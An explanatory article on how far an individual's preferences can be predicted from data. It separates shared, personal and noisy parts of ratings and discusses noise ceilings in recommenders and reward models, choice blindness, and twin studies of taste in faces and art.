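# Limits on predicting an individual's preferences from data

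## What it means to predict one person's preference

Predicting an individual's preference means estimating how much a particular person will like a particular option before that person has rated it. Streaming services do this for films, shops for products and dating companies for people. Suppose an AI assistant has a record of months of conversation with a user and predicts that she will like X more than two other people, Y and Z. If she meets all three and does like X most, the prediction may reflect something particular to her, or only the fact that nearly everyone likes X. In the second case, the assistant could have made the same prediction without any data about her.

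How well a human or machine can predict a person's liking for an item X depends on which part of that liking is being predicted. She shares some of it with most people. Some is peculiar to her or specific to the combination of her and X, and some is noise that would change if she answered again next week. Data help predict some of these parts much more than others, so it helps to separate them before asking how good a prediction is.

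### When the liking happens

Here, a preference means a rating a person gives or a choice they make at a particular time. Someone may like another person on sight, like them less after an evening together, and a year later be glad or sorry to have met them. A predictor can be right about one of these and wrong about the others.

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes decision utility, the weight an outcome carries in a choice, from experienced utility, how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome is while it lasts. It distinguishes both from remembered utility, the person's verdict afterwards. The paper gives the example of a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is equally willing to use either toaster. An accurate record of his choices would therefore not show which toaster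 hurts him.

People with normal memories show a milder version of the same gap. Kahneman and colleagues describe a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients. For a random half of them, doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination ended. The extra minute was uncomfortable, though for many patients it was less painful than what came just before. This group rated the whole procedure better afterwards than the other half did. Someone choosing for these patients would pick the short procedure to minimise their moment-by-moment discomfort, but the long one to maximise their later ratings.

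The way a person chooses can also change what she chooses and how she feels about it later. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) let people pick a poster to take home. The people they told to think about their reasons picked a different type of poster from the others and were less satisfied with it three weeks later. Online platforms face a related difficulty because they mostly see behaviour in the moment. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) presents a mathematical model in which some users have long sessions on a platform but get very little out of them, so the platform can predict their use accurately while misjudging how much they benefit.

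People can't always predict their own preferences either. Kahneman and colleagues cite two experiments in which people repeatedly had the same ice cream, low-fat yogurt or music for a week, and were poor at predicting whether they would come to like it more or less. A prediction of what someone will like therefore needs to specify when, such as at first meeting, after an hour or after three weeks. Most of the evidence on attraction concerns the first few minutes after people meet.

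### The parts of a rating

Write y(i,j) for the rating that person i gives option j. It is a sum:

y(i,j) = average + rater effect of i + target effect of j + pair-specific effect of i and j + noise

The average is taken over all people and all options. The rater effect is how much person i likes options in general, compared with other people. The target effect is how much people in general like option j, compared with other options. The pair-specific effect is how much more or less i likes j than expected from those two effects. Noise is whatever changes when the same person answers the same question again.

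The social relations model divides one person's rating of another into three parts. The psychologists David Kenny and Lawrence La Voie developed it in the 1980s, according to UC Davis. Kenny (2020), in *The Atomic Structure of Interpersonal Perception*, explains it with a music fan, Dave, who thinks Beyoncé is talented. Dave may find singers in general talented, fans in general may find Beyoncé talented, and Dave may see a talent in her that neither fact accounts for. His opinion feels to him like a single thing, and separating its parts requires ratings by other fans and ratings of other singers.

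Survey researchers use the same split for answers to questions. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) starts from the average answer to each question and divides a person's differences from that average into a general part, a question-specific part and noise. The psychologist Paul Eastwick, who studies attraction, prefers everyday words. The terms correspond as follows.

| Part | Ratings of people | Eastwick's word | Survey answers |
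|---|---|---|---|
| Rater effect | Actor or perceiver effect | Selectivity | Person signal |
| Target effect | Partner or target effect | Desirability | Item mean |
| Pair-specific effect | Relationship effect | Compatibility | Person-by-item signal |
| Noise | Error | (none) | Noise |

Two of the matches are slightly inexact. A more selective person has a lower rater effect, and the item mean is the target effect plus the overall average.

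The split can change the answer to an ordinary question, such as whether people like those who like them. Kenny recalls that in 1980 the theoretical case for this was strong and the evidence weak. Working with William Nasby, he found that raw ratings had mixed two different correlations. People who like others in general are not, on average, any better liked, and that correlation is near zero. But there is a substantial correlation between two people's particular liking for each other. If Ann likes Ben more than her general warmth and his general popularity would explain, Ben tends to particularly like Ann too.

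With only one rating per pair, researchers cannot separate the last two terms of the sum, the relationship effect and the error. A surprising rating of 9 may reflect real affinity or a good mood. Kenny notes in *Mathematics of the SRM* that most of the error ends up in the relationship variance unless researchers measure the same liking twice or in two different ways.

### Nine ratings, worked through

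Ann, Ben and Cat each rate X, Y and Z from 1 to 9. Suppose for simplicity that their answers contain no noise. The overall average is 5. Each cell below shows the rating, then the sum of the average and the two general effects, then the pair-specific effect.

| | X | Y | Z | Rater effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 9 = 7 + 2 | 4 = 6 − 2 | 5 = 5 + 0 | +1 |
| Ben | 4 = 6 − 2 | 5 = 5 + 0 | 6 = 4 + 2 | 0 |
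| Cat | 5 = 5 + 0 | 6 = 4 + 2 | 1 = 3 − 2 | −1 |
| Target effect | +1 | 0 | −1 | |

The squared distances of the nine ratings from 5 add up to 36, so the total variance is 36/9 = 4. Rater effects and target effects each contribute 2/3, which together is a third of the total. Pair-specific effects contribute the remaining 8/3, which is two thirds of the total.

A predictor given the exact value of every rater effect and every target effect explains 33% of the variance, which would count as a strong result in much of social science. It predicts that X is each person's favourite, because X has the highest target effect. This is right for Ann, but Cat likes Y best, and Ben likes Z best and X least, although the predictor ranks Z last for him. The predictor is therefore right for one person out of three, the same as the average for random guessing.

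Half of the predictor's 33% comes from the rater effect, which can't help with the choice because it moves all of a person's forecasts up or down together and leaves their order unchanged. Knowing only the pair-specific effects would identify all three favourites. These results depend on the sizes of the effects. If everyone agreed that X was far better company than Y or Z, the target effect would pick the right person nearly every time, and the assistant would not need to know its user. Researchers must measure the size of the pair-specific part separately for faces, films, essays and political opinions.

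Measuring a rater's generosity takes more than nine ratings. Ann's average over three people still depends a good deal on her feelings about those three in particular, and these would average out only over many ratings. Kenny's correction subtracts their remaining effect from the variance of the estimated rater effects. In his worked example with six people, it removes 0.466 from a variance of 1.772. If the grid above were treated as a sample from a larger group, the standard version of the correction would give a rater variance of −1, which researchers would treat as zero. The grid therefore illustrates the arithmetic but would not be evidence that Ann is generous.

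### Variance explained, and the average to beat

Variance explained, written R², compares a model's errors with those of a very lazy rival:

R² = 1 − (the model's squared error) / (the squared error of always guessing the average)

*The out-of-sample R²* (Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere, 2023) defines R² as a comparison between a model's predictions and those of a simple baseline, the "null model". On the answers used to fit the model, R² lies between 0 and 1. On new answers, it still cannot exceed 1 but has no lower limit, and a negative value means that the null model predicts better.

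Ann's row shows how this happens. Suppose the assistant has a detailed but mistaken picture of her and forecasts 4, 5 and 9 for X, Y and Z. Her real ratings are 9, 4 and 5, so the squared errors are 25, 1 and 16, a total of 42. Guessing 5 each time, without using any information about her, would have given a total of 17. The assistant's R² for Ann is therefore 1 − 42/17, or about −1.5.

A model can score below zero without being so badly mistaken. It must estimate a weight for each fact about a person from limited data, and every slightly wrong weight adds error. In *Designing for Prediction*, Tipton (2026) works out how strong the true relationship must be for ordinary least-squares regression to predict held-out cases as well as the mean does. With 100 people and 10 predictors, evenly arranged, the relationship must explain about 12% of the variance. With 50 predictors, it must explain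 just over half. More facts about each person can therefore make the forecasts worse. Tipton applies the formulas to a published study that predicted personality from smartphone behaviour. She finds that least squares had no realistic chance of beating the mean, but that ridge regression, which shrinks the weights towards zero, did have one.

A score at or below zero shows that a particular model failed with particular data. Judging whether there was anything to find also requires knowing how large the study was and whether the same method succeeds with other information.

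A prediction can get a positive score without using any knowledge of the individual, because the formula compares it only with guessing one number for everything. In the grid, making the same predictions for every person, 6 for X, 5 for Y and 4 for Z, explains 17% of the variance. This is the average-answer baseline, which predicts that everyone will give the average answer to a question or the average rating of an option. A personalised prediction has to beat this baseline before anyone can credit the personalisation.

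Researchers often leave out the comparison with the average-answer baseline. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that used language models in place of survey participants. Six compared the predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions, and none of the six reported the baseline. Ahn and colleagues then ran it on four public datasets, and it scored higher than the language models on all four. The models had looked accurate largely because most people give roughly the usual answer to most questions.

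Their remedy is to subtract the average answer to each question from both the real answers and the predictions, then score what is left using a squared correlation. This is more lenient than R² because it cannot go negative, and it gives a perfect score to predictions that are perfectly correlated with the answers but far too small. Predictions can also still score better by reflecting that Ann rates everyone highly. For the assistant choosing among three people, the stricter test is whether it orders X, Y and Z for this user better than the crowd's ordering does.

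### Why partner choice is the main case

Separating these parts requires crossed data, in which many people rate many of the same options. If Ann rates only X, her 9 may come from Ann, from X or from the two together, and no statistical method can separate these sources. Data on married couples usually have this problem because each spouse rates only one partner. Speed-dating events avoid it because each person rates several others. In the two studies reported in *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* by Joel, Eastwick and Finkel, each student met about twelve others for four minutes apiece and rated each one on a 9-point scale straight afterwards. Kenny (1998), in *Social Relations Modeling Information*, calls this a block design, in which one group rates another and each group has at least two people. The students also answered three questions about each date, which lets the analysis separate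 some of the error from the pair-specific effect.

Companies charge to help people find a romantic partner. Joel and colleagues point out that a service that could predict only the general effects might still be of some use, by steering customers away from people who like nobody or whom nobody likes. But customers pay for a match with someone who suits them in particular. That depends on the pair-specific effect, which has proved very hard to predict before two people meet.

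The failure probably isn't due to a lack of effort. The questionnaire for these studies combined measures from decades of research on attraction and relationships, and by March 2017 other researchers had cited those measures 96,236 times. Few other kinds of preference have had as much research into which facts about a person predict them.

Unlike a film or a survey question, a person also forms an opinion of whoever is rating them. X may be warmer or duller company with Ann than with Ben, so part of what Ann rates may not exist until she and X start talking.

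## How inconsistent choices cap accuracy

Even after Ann has met X, she may not report her opinion of X the same way every time. She might give X a 9 on Friday and a 7 on Monday, although nothing has happened between them since. Even a perfect model of her lasting tastes would get at least one of those ratings wrong. Researchers can estimate how much this inconsistency limits accuracy by asking people the same question twice.

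### The best possible score on a rating

Suppose many people rate many options on two occasions, and the noise in the second set of ratings has nothing to do with the noise in the first. The two sets then have only the stable part in common. The correlation between them is the test-retest reliability:

reliability = stable variance / (stable variance + noise variance)

If the reliability is 0.6, 60% of the variance in the ratings is stable and 40% is noise. The best possible predictor would forecast the stable part exactly and miss only the noise. It would explain 60% of the variance in a single set of answers, and its forecasts would correlate with those answers at √0.6, or about 0.77. These two figures are the noise ceilings for variance explained and for correlation.

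Ann's own earlier answer is a much worse guide, because it also contains noise. Earlier answers correlate with later ones at 0.6, so a single earlier answer can explain only 0.6² = 36% of the variance in the next. To reach 36%, a predictor has to move each earlier answer 40% of the way towards the average, because an unusually high or low rating is partly noise. If it repeats the earlier answer unchanged, it explains only 20%, because its errors contain the noise from both occasions, 40% plus 40%. The average of two earlier answers can explain 45% of the variance and the average of five can explain 53%, but the limit is 60% however many are averaged.

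High reliability may come largely from shared tastes. Suppose target effects make up 40% of the variance in some ratings, pair-specific effects 20% and noise 40%. The reliability is again 0.6. But after subtracting each option's average rating, only 20 of the remaining 60 percentage points of variance are stable, so the highest possible correlation between predictions and the adjusted ratings is √(1/3), or about 0.58. A company's customers could rate films very consistently even if their personal tastes differ little.

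The ceiling also depends on whether the target is one person's answer or an average over several people. In *SCRIBE*, Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026) had 921 people rate how strongly various properties apply to various words, and used language models to predict the average of eight people's ratings. Single ratings by different people agreed weakly, with reliabilities from 0.24 to 0.40. Averages of eight had reliabilities from 0.72 to 0.84, which puts the ceiling on a model's correlation with them at 0.85 to 0.92. The models reached 75% to 81% of that ceiling. Here, disagreement between people counts as noise, and averaging removes most of it. Predicting one person's answers requires knowing how much of that person's disagreement with others is stable, which only repeated answers from the same people can establish.

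### Film ratings, given twice

Hill, Stead and colleagues (1995), in *Recommending And Evaluating Choices In A Virtual Community Of Use*, describe a film recommender that a research group at Bellcore, a telecommunications laboratory, ran by email in the early 1990s. Its 291 users rated films from 1 to 10. The researchers asked 100 early users to rate the same films again six weeks after their first ratings, and 22 did. Three of the new sets matched the old ones perfectly, so the researchers discarded them as copies. For the other 19 people, the two sets correlated at 0.83, which gives a ceiling of √0.83, or 0.91, on the correlation between predictions and ratings. The recommender's predictions correlated at 0.62 with ratings that the researchers had held back, compared with 0.22 for the ratings of two well-known critics.

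The recommender explained about 38% of the variance, less than half of the 83% that was stable enough to predict. The 83% figure comes from 19 volunteers who were willing to go through a list of 500 films a second time. They were probably more careful than the average user, in which case the real limit was lower.

By 2004 progress seemed to have slowed. *Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2004) notes that many new algorithms had an average error of 0.73 on a five-point scale and that, once tuned, they all did about equally well. It suggests they may have been approaching a "magic barrier" set by people's own variability. Other researchers then looked for the barrier using repeat ratings. Amatriain and colleagues used them in 2009 to describe the noise in film ratings, according to *The Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* by Bellogín, Said and de Vries.

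Said, Jain and colleagues (2012), in *Users and Noise*, gave the barrier a mathematical definition, and Said and Bellogín (2018), in *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior*, go through the derivation. They treat each rating as the rating this user would give this film on average, plus an error that averages zero. A recommender that knew all these expected ratings would have the smallest possible squared error, and what remained would be the noise variance:

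magic barrier = √(average noise variance)

This expresses the noise ceiling as the lowest typical error, in points on the rating scale, that any recommender can expect to have.

To measure the noise in people's ratings, researchers had 306 users of Moviepilot, a commercial film site, each re-rate at least 20 films in spring 2011. This produced 6,299 pairs of old and new ratings. The noise has to be estimated from the difference between the two ratings in each pair. That difference contains the noise of both ratings, so its typical size is √2 times the noise in one. The formula in Bellogín and colleagues omits the division by √2, which makes the barrier, the lowest error a recommender can achieve, about 41% too high. The procedure in Said and Bellogín, applied to two ratings, divides by 2 and makes it about 29% too low. An estimate that is too high could persuade a company to stop improving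 its recommender too early, while one that is too low could lead it to pursue impossible improvements.

Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, had 67 people rate five trailers five times each, with other trailers in between to make the earlier ratings harder to remember. Only about 35% gave constant ratings, while around half used two different ratings and 15% used three or more. Jasberg and Sizov put the barrier at about 0.73 on a five-star scale, but they included only the 213 of 335 combinations of person and trailer in which the rating changed at least once. Including the constant ones would lower the figure to about 0.58.

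They then applied the same pattern of noise to the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict film ratings. That gave a barrier of about 0.67, while the winning entry had an error of 0.86, so they concluded that the error could still fall by about a fifth. This estimate assumes that Netflix customers rated whole films about as inconsistently as 67 people rated trailers. If the barrier is too high for the reason above, the error could have fallen further.

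Noise also makes good recommenders hard to tell apart. Jasberg and Sizov built three artificial recommenders and scored them against each round of trailer ratings. The ranking of the three changed between rounds, even though the same people rated the same trailers. A company that compares two strong systems on only one set of ratings may be choosing between them by luck.

Some people's ratings are easier to predict than others'. On Moviepilot's 100-point scale, Bellogín and colleagues found an error of 20.1 for the half of users whose ratings varied least within each kind of film, and 26.3 for the other half. The steadier users also tended to be more consistent when they rated the same film again. But part of the gap arises simply because ratings that vary less are easier to predict. If someone gives nearly every film a 70, a recommender can predict her ratings to within a few points without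 any information about her taste.

### The best possible score on a choice

Instead of collecting ratings, many AI companies show people two answers from a language model and ask which is better. Suppose Ann picks answer A over answer B with probability 0.8 each time she is asked. Always predicting A is right 80% of the time, and nobody can do better without knowing something about the particular occasion. Predicting that she will repeat her earlier choice is right only 68% of the time, because she picks A twice with probability 0.64 and B twice with probability 0.04.

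Some researchers report a model's accuracy as a fraction of people's agreement with themselves. By that measure, a model that always predicted A for Ann would score 80/68, or 118%. The score can exceed 100% because Ann's single earlier choice was not the best available forecast of her later one. The often-quoted 85% figure for language models that simulate real people is the same kind of ratio, so it does not mean that the models reach 85% of the highest possible accuracy.

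The same rate of self-agreement can go with different ceilings on accuracy. If Ann picks one option 80% of the time and the other 20% on every question, she agrees with herself 68% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. If instead she is certain about 36% of the questions and picks either option with equal chance on the rest, she still agrees with herself 68% of the time, but the ceiling is also 68%. In general, when people agree with themselves a fraction a of the time, the ceiling on a two-way choice lies between a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. Asking each question more than twice would narrow the range.

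*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how consistently people chose between two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. A language model wrote both answers, one with access to personal information about the person and one without. Three days later, ten people judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". Not every mismatch was a reversal, because they could also say "about the same".

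The researchers then trained a reward model, which learns from people's choices to predict which answer they will prefer. They tested it only on pairs with a clear preference, and it was right 72.8% of the time, close to the 73.9% self-agreement rate. The model could be near the ceiling on accuracy or well below it, because if ties are ignored, self-agreement of 73.9% is compatible with a ceiling anywhere from 74% to 85%. The 73.9% is also uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way, since it comes from only 46 judgements. The model would probably do worse on slight preferences, where people have trouble predicting their own choices.

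Random errors in the answers used for training partly cancel out over many examples, so they don't cap accuracy in the same way. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on choices after reversing some of them. Reversing 10% at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the narrowest margins removed nearly everything the models could learn, while reversing the 30% with the widest margins left most of it intact. People are also least consistent when the options are close, so real noise may do more harm than the same amount of random noise.

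### Why answers change

People's ratings can change with their mood or the company they are in. People may also use the scale differently, giving a good film a 7 one week and an 8 the next. Said and Bellogín treat causes like these, along with real changes of taste, as noise.

Real changes in taste should be counted separately from momentary noise if a predictor could track them. Telling the two apart takes at least three sets of answers. Suppose answers a month apart correlate at 0.6, but answers two months apart correlate at only 0.45. If momentary noise were the only problem, the longer gap would not lower the correlation. On the simplest model, in which each answer is equally noisy and taste drifts at a steady rate, the reliability is 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.45 = 0.8. Momentary noise then accounts for only 20% of the variance, and the rest of the disagreement comes from changes in taste. A predictor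 with up-to-date information about a person could therefore do better than the correlation of 0.6 suggests.

How a question is presented also changes the answer. Wu recalls an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and people instead described nonexistent differences between the stockings.

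Some people have no opinion on a question until someone asks it. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that the same people's answers to some political questions, given at different times, were only weakly correlated. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) connects this to the way companies train language models on people's judgements. It distinguishes a "non-attitude", an answer with no preference behind it, from a constructed preference, which a person puts together on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. A constructed preference still carries information. For example, someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A that may be worth learning.

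In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people would choose A over B when offered both, yet assign B a higher value when they valued the two separately. Test-retest reliability could be high for both ways of asking even though the answers conflict, and a model trained on the valuations would keep getting the choices wrong. A noise ceiling therefore applies to one way of asking, and a model trained on another may never get near it.

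People can also answer consistently while interpreting the same question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. Each would give the same answers on a retest, so their disagreement would look like a difference in taste, even though it comes partly from how they read the question.

These problems can change what a company concludes. Ghafouri and colleagues examined datasets in which people had judged language models' answers or how harmful prompts were. Removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistency had been purely random, removing those people should have changed the averages much less.

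### Choice blindness

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, secretly swapped the chosen face for the other, and asked them to explain their choice. According to Wu, people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they often gave detailed and confident reasons for a choice they had not made. The researchers called this choice blindness.

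Wu repeated the procedure with language models' answers. Fifty people recruited online read pairs of answers and picked the better one. In four trials per person, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected, told them they had picked it, and asked why. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four. One participant picked an answer explaining how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer, then praised the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, as "specific and accurate".

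People who miss a swap may still have preferences and choose consistently. Someone might pick the same face ten times out of ten and still fail to notice when an experimenter hands her the other one. In Wu's experiment, people could not see the two answers side by side when they explained their choice, so they had to remember a text they had read briefly and had little reason to care about. Some of their explanations fitted the answer they had chosen, which suggests that they remembered something of it. People also catch more swaps when they have firmer views. In experiments on moral and political attitudes that Wu cites, they noticed a third to a half of the swaps.

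The experiments are better evidence about explanations. If Ann can sincerely justify a choice she never made, her explanations of her real choices are weak evidence of what caused them. A predictor that learns from those explanations may learn reasons she made up afterwards. The swaps can also change later preferences. Wu cites studies in which people's altered choices of faces carried over into their later choices, and secretly reversed political answers shifted how people intended to vote. Asking someone about her preferences may therefore change what a second question is supposed to measure.

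### Two senses of "irreducible"

Researchers sometimes call the variance that a model fails to explain "irreducible". The law of total variance helps to pin down what this could mean. Let D be the data that a predictor may use:

total variance = variance of the best forecasts from D + average variance left once D is known

The last term depends on D. Suppose Ann is rested half the time and tired the other half. She rates an evening with X at about 8 when rested and about 4 when tired, with chance moving each rating one point up or down. Her possible ratings are 9, 7, 5 and 3, all equally likely, with an average of 6 and a variance of 5. A predictor that knows only that Ann is rating X should forecast 6, which leaves the full variance of 5 unexplained. If it also knows whether she is tired, the unexplained variance falls to 1.

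If Ann were retested on different days, all 5 units would be counted as noise, because her rating changes when someone asks her again. So the noise ceiling applies only to predictors that use who is rating what and have no information about the occasion. The magic barrier has the same limit, since its ideal recommender has each user's expected rating of each film but no information about the user's day. Kolling and colleagues measured a similar effect by putting words into sentences designed to weaken or strengthen a property. For example, a knife might chop vegetables in one sentence and cut someone in another. The average rating of the property was 2.67 out of 6 in the weakening sentences and 4.23 in the strengthening ones. Someone who recorded the words but not the sentences would have mistaken that difference for inconsistency.

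Variance can be irreducible in the weaker sense that some particular data, such as a questionnaire, can't account for it, or in the stronger sense that it would remain even for a predictor that had everything anyone could observe before the answer. People often infer the second from the first. For example, a study may find that a hundred questions about two people don't predict whether they will like each other, and readers may conclude that nothing could.

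One model's failure doesn't establish even the weaker claim. That claim becomes convincing when several kinds of model fail, data from more people no longer improves their accuracy, and the same questionnaire predicts some other outcome. The outcome the models fail to predict must also be reliable enough to predict. Ideally, researchers would measure how much outcomes differ among people who gave identical answers, but with a hundred questions hardly any two people match.

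A retest can show that predictions were poor because of the data used to make them. Suppose people's ratings have a reliability of 0.6 and a questionnaire explains 5% of their variance. Then 55% of the variance is stable but not explained by the questionnaire. At least some of that 55% could be predicted from other data, since a single earlier rating would have explained 36% of the variance.

Repeated failures to predict choices cannot prove the stronger claim, because another kind of data might succeed. The best evidence for it is an event that determines the outcome but happens after the forecast. If an experimenter tosses a coin to decide which option a person sees first, and the order affects the choice, then no earlier information about that person can predict the coin's contribution, though someone who sees the coin land can. This evidence therefore supports a limit only on forecasts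 made before the event. To argue that some variance is beyond any forecast, researchers would have to hold the wording, order, mood and setting constant and still see people's answers change, and they could never be sure that they had held everything constant.

The retest argument is hard to apply to people who have not met, because Ann has not yet rated X. If she gives X the same rating twice after their first evening, her liking is stable by then, but that doesn't show that anyone could have predicted it before they met.

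## How much of taste is personal, and where it comes from

Photographs of faces avoid this problem because they do not change between Friday and Monday or behave differently with different people. Researchers can therefore separate out the noise by showing the same hundred faces to the same people twice. They can then split the stable part into shared taste, which is the spread of the target effects, and private taste, which is mainly the spread of the pair-specific effects.

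### The beholder index

In 2006 the psychologist Johannes Hönekopp used this design to compare the two. He summarised the result in a "beholder index", which Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, define as follows:

beholder index = pair-specific variance / (pair-specific variance + target variance)

A value of 0 means everyone has the same lasting taste in faces, and a value of 1 means people have no taste in common. A second version adds the variance of the rater effects to the top and bottom of the fraction, treating a tendency to like most faces as a matter of taste. The first version is more useful for predicting choices, because rater effects don't change them. For the nine ratings by Ann, Ben and Cat, the first version would be 0.8.

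Hönekopp found that shared and private taste contributed about equally to judgements of faces. The review *Facial attractiveness* also counts people's inconsistency with themselves, and attributes about 50% of the variance in ratings to it, 25% to shared taste and 25% to private taste.

Earlier research made it look as if people largely agree on attractiveness, because it focused on average ratings. Averages hide much of the disagreement, as they did with the word ratings that Kolling and colleagues collected. If two people's ratings typically correlate at r, the average ratings of n people have a reliability of nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). With r = 0.2 and n = 47, this is 0.92. Leder and colleagues found almost exactly these figures for abstract art. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, average beauty ratings of a set of images had a reliability of 0.976, although two people's ratings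 correlated at only 0.40 on average.

Leder and colleagues repeated Hönekopp's procedure with 95 women, mostly psychology students in Vienna, who rated 100 male faces and 100 abstract artworks on a seven-point scale and did so again a week later. About half of the women rated the images by their own taste, with these results:

| Share of variance | Faces | Abstract art |
|---|---|---|
| Target effect (shared taste) | 44.7% | 15.9% |
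| Pair-specific effect (private taste) | 25.7% | 46.5% |
| Rater effect | 9.9% | 13.2% |
| Noise | 18.2% | 22.6% |
| Beholder index | 0.36 | 0.74 |

The index of 0.36 for faces is lower than Hönekopp's estimate of one half, but the two don't necessarily conflict. The index depends on which faces people see, and Leder and colleagues deliberately chose a varied set. If the faces' average ratings had been half as spread out and private taste had stayed the same, the target variance would have been a quarter as large and the index would have been 0.70. *Facial attractiveness* notes that private taste matters more among similar faces, such as those of beauty contestants. It would also matter more on a dating site that had already filtered out its least popular members.

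### Where private taste is largest

Taste in abstract art is more personal than taste in anything else researchers have compared directly. *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) found high agreement about faces and natural landscapes and less about paintings and architecture. Each person's own preferences were about equally consistent in all four categories, so carelessness doesn't explain the disagreement about art. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2018) suggests that people may agree less about art and architecture because the features of these artifacts have no clear relevance to most people's lives.

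A larger dataset gives a similar ordering. Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, reanalysed ratings by more than 1,500 Australian twins. Differences between individuals, including rater effects, made up 69% of the variance for abstract images, 44% for faces and 35% for scenes. The Vienna figures, calculated the same way, are 60% for abstract art and 36% for faces. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* reports low agreement on every measure, so taste in voices also seems to be mostly personal.

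Judgements with a factual answer leave little room for personal opinion. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people's ratings of the gender of unfamiliar faces correlated at 0.87 with their own earlier ratings and at 0.79 with other people's. For ratings of how dominant a face looked, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37.

If the effects behind the Vienna figures follow bell curves, a predictor using only the crowd's ranking would be right about 79% of the time when picking which of two random faces a woman lastingly prefers, and about 67% of the time for two random artworks. A personalised predictor therefore has more room to improve on the crowd for art than for faces.

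However, people may not know how others would rank the images. Leder and colleagues asked the other half of the women to rate the images as people in general would. For faces, their average guesses correlated at 0.98 with the first group's average liking, but for artworks the correlation was only 0.64. The women also disagreed about what other people would like. The beholder index for these guesses was 0.68 for art, not much below the 0.74 for the first group's own taste.

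### What twins show about the source of private taste

The source of private taste determines which data could predict it. If it came mainly from genes or upbringing, data about Ann's relatives or childhood could reveal a good deal about her taste.

Twin studies try to separate these sources. Identical twins share essentially all of their genes and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people, while both kinds usually grow up in one home. If identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins, researchers attribute the difference to genes. They attribute any further similarity to the shared home, and whatever makes identical twins differ to the "individual environment". In the simplest version, with r for the correlation between twins:

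- genes = 2 × (r for identical twins − r for fraternal twins)
- family environment = 2 × (r for fraternal twins) − (r for identical twins)
- individual environment = 1 − (r for identical twins)

Laura Germine, Jeremy Wilmer and colleagues applied this method to face preferences in 2015. According to Neuroscience News' *Why Beauty Really is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they first studied more than 35,000 visitors to a research website and used the results to design an efficient test. They then had 547 pairs of identical twins and 214 pairs of same-sex fraternal twins rate 200 faces. The New Statesman (2015) puts the individual environment's share at 78%, and Bignardi and colleagues put the genetic share at 22%, which leaves roughly nothing for the family. By the formulas above, these shares imply correlations of about 0.22 between identical twins and 0.11 between fraternal twins.

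Germine suggests that the important experiences may include those with friends, peers and the media. But the researchers did not measure these experiences. They inferred the role of experience from the variation that genes and family did not explain, which also includes the effects of chance events in development and measurement error. If a test of taste had a reliability of 0.8, for example, measurement error would account for 20 of the 78 percentage points attributed to the individual environment.

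Bignardi and colleagues also object that Germine's score mainly reflects how closely a person's ratings follow the average. Two people can be equally far from the average and like opposite faces. So a twin study of such scores shows why some people have unusual taste, but not why one person likes a face that another dislikes.

Bignardi and colleagues compared the twins' ratings directly. Averaged over abstract images, scenes and faces, the ratings correlated at 0.64 for identical twins, 0.60 for fraternal twins and 0.54 for unrelated pairs. They call the genetic effect on which images people prefer small. It may be a larger part of private taste, meaning taste that strangers don't share, than these figures suggest, because the 0.54 reflects taste that strangers do share. If people's ratings correlated at 0.8 with their own ratings on another occasion, private taste would account for the remaining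 0.26. Identical twins would have 0.10 of that in common, or about two fifths. Most private taste would still differ between two people with the same genes and the same childhood home.

The twin method also assumes that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than those of fraternal twins. If people treat identical twins more alike, the method wrongly attributes some of the effect to genes, so the true genetic share would be lower still. Bignardi and colleagues add that such shares apply only to a particular population and environment.

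Later results for faces are broadly similar. Using their own measure of typicality, Bignardi and colleagues estimated that genes explained 33% of the variation in Germine's data and 31% in a second set of Australian twins. Sutherland, Burton and colleagues had collected the second set. In *Individual differences in trust evaluations are shaped mostly by environments, not genes* (2020), they also found that personal experience explained most of the variation in which faces people trust. For abstract images, however, family environment explained 29% of the variation in typicality and genes explained none.

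Some narrower preferences depend more on genes. Verweij, Burri and Zietsch (2012), in *Evidence for Genetic Variation in Human Mate Preferences*, asked twins to choose between options such as hair colours or heights in a partner, and estimated that genes accounted for between zero and 57% of the variation in preferences, depending on the trait. The people someone spends time with may also matter. Mind Hacks' *Social influences on the beautiful face* (2008) describes a study by Bronstad and Russell in which family members and friends agreed more than other people did about which faces were attractive. Friends may have influenced each other's taste or had similar taste to begin with.

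### The partners of twins

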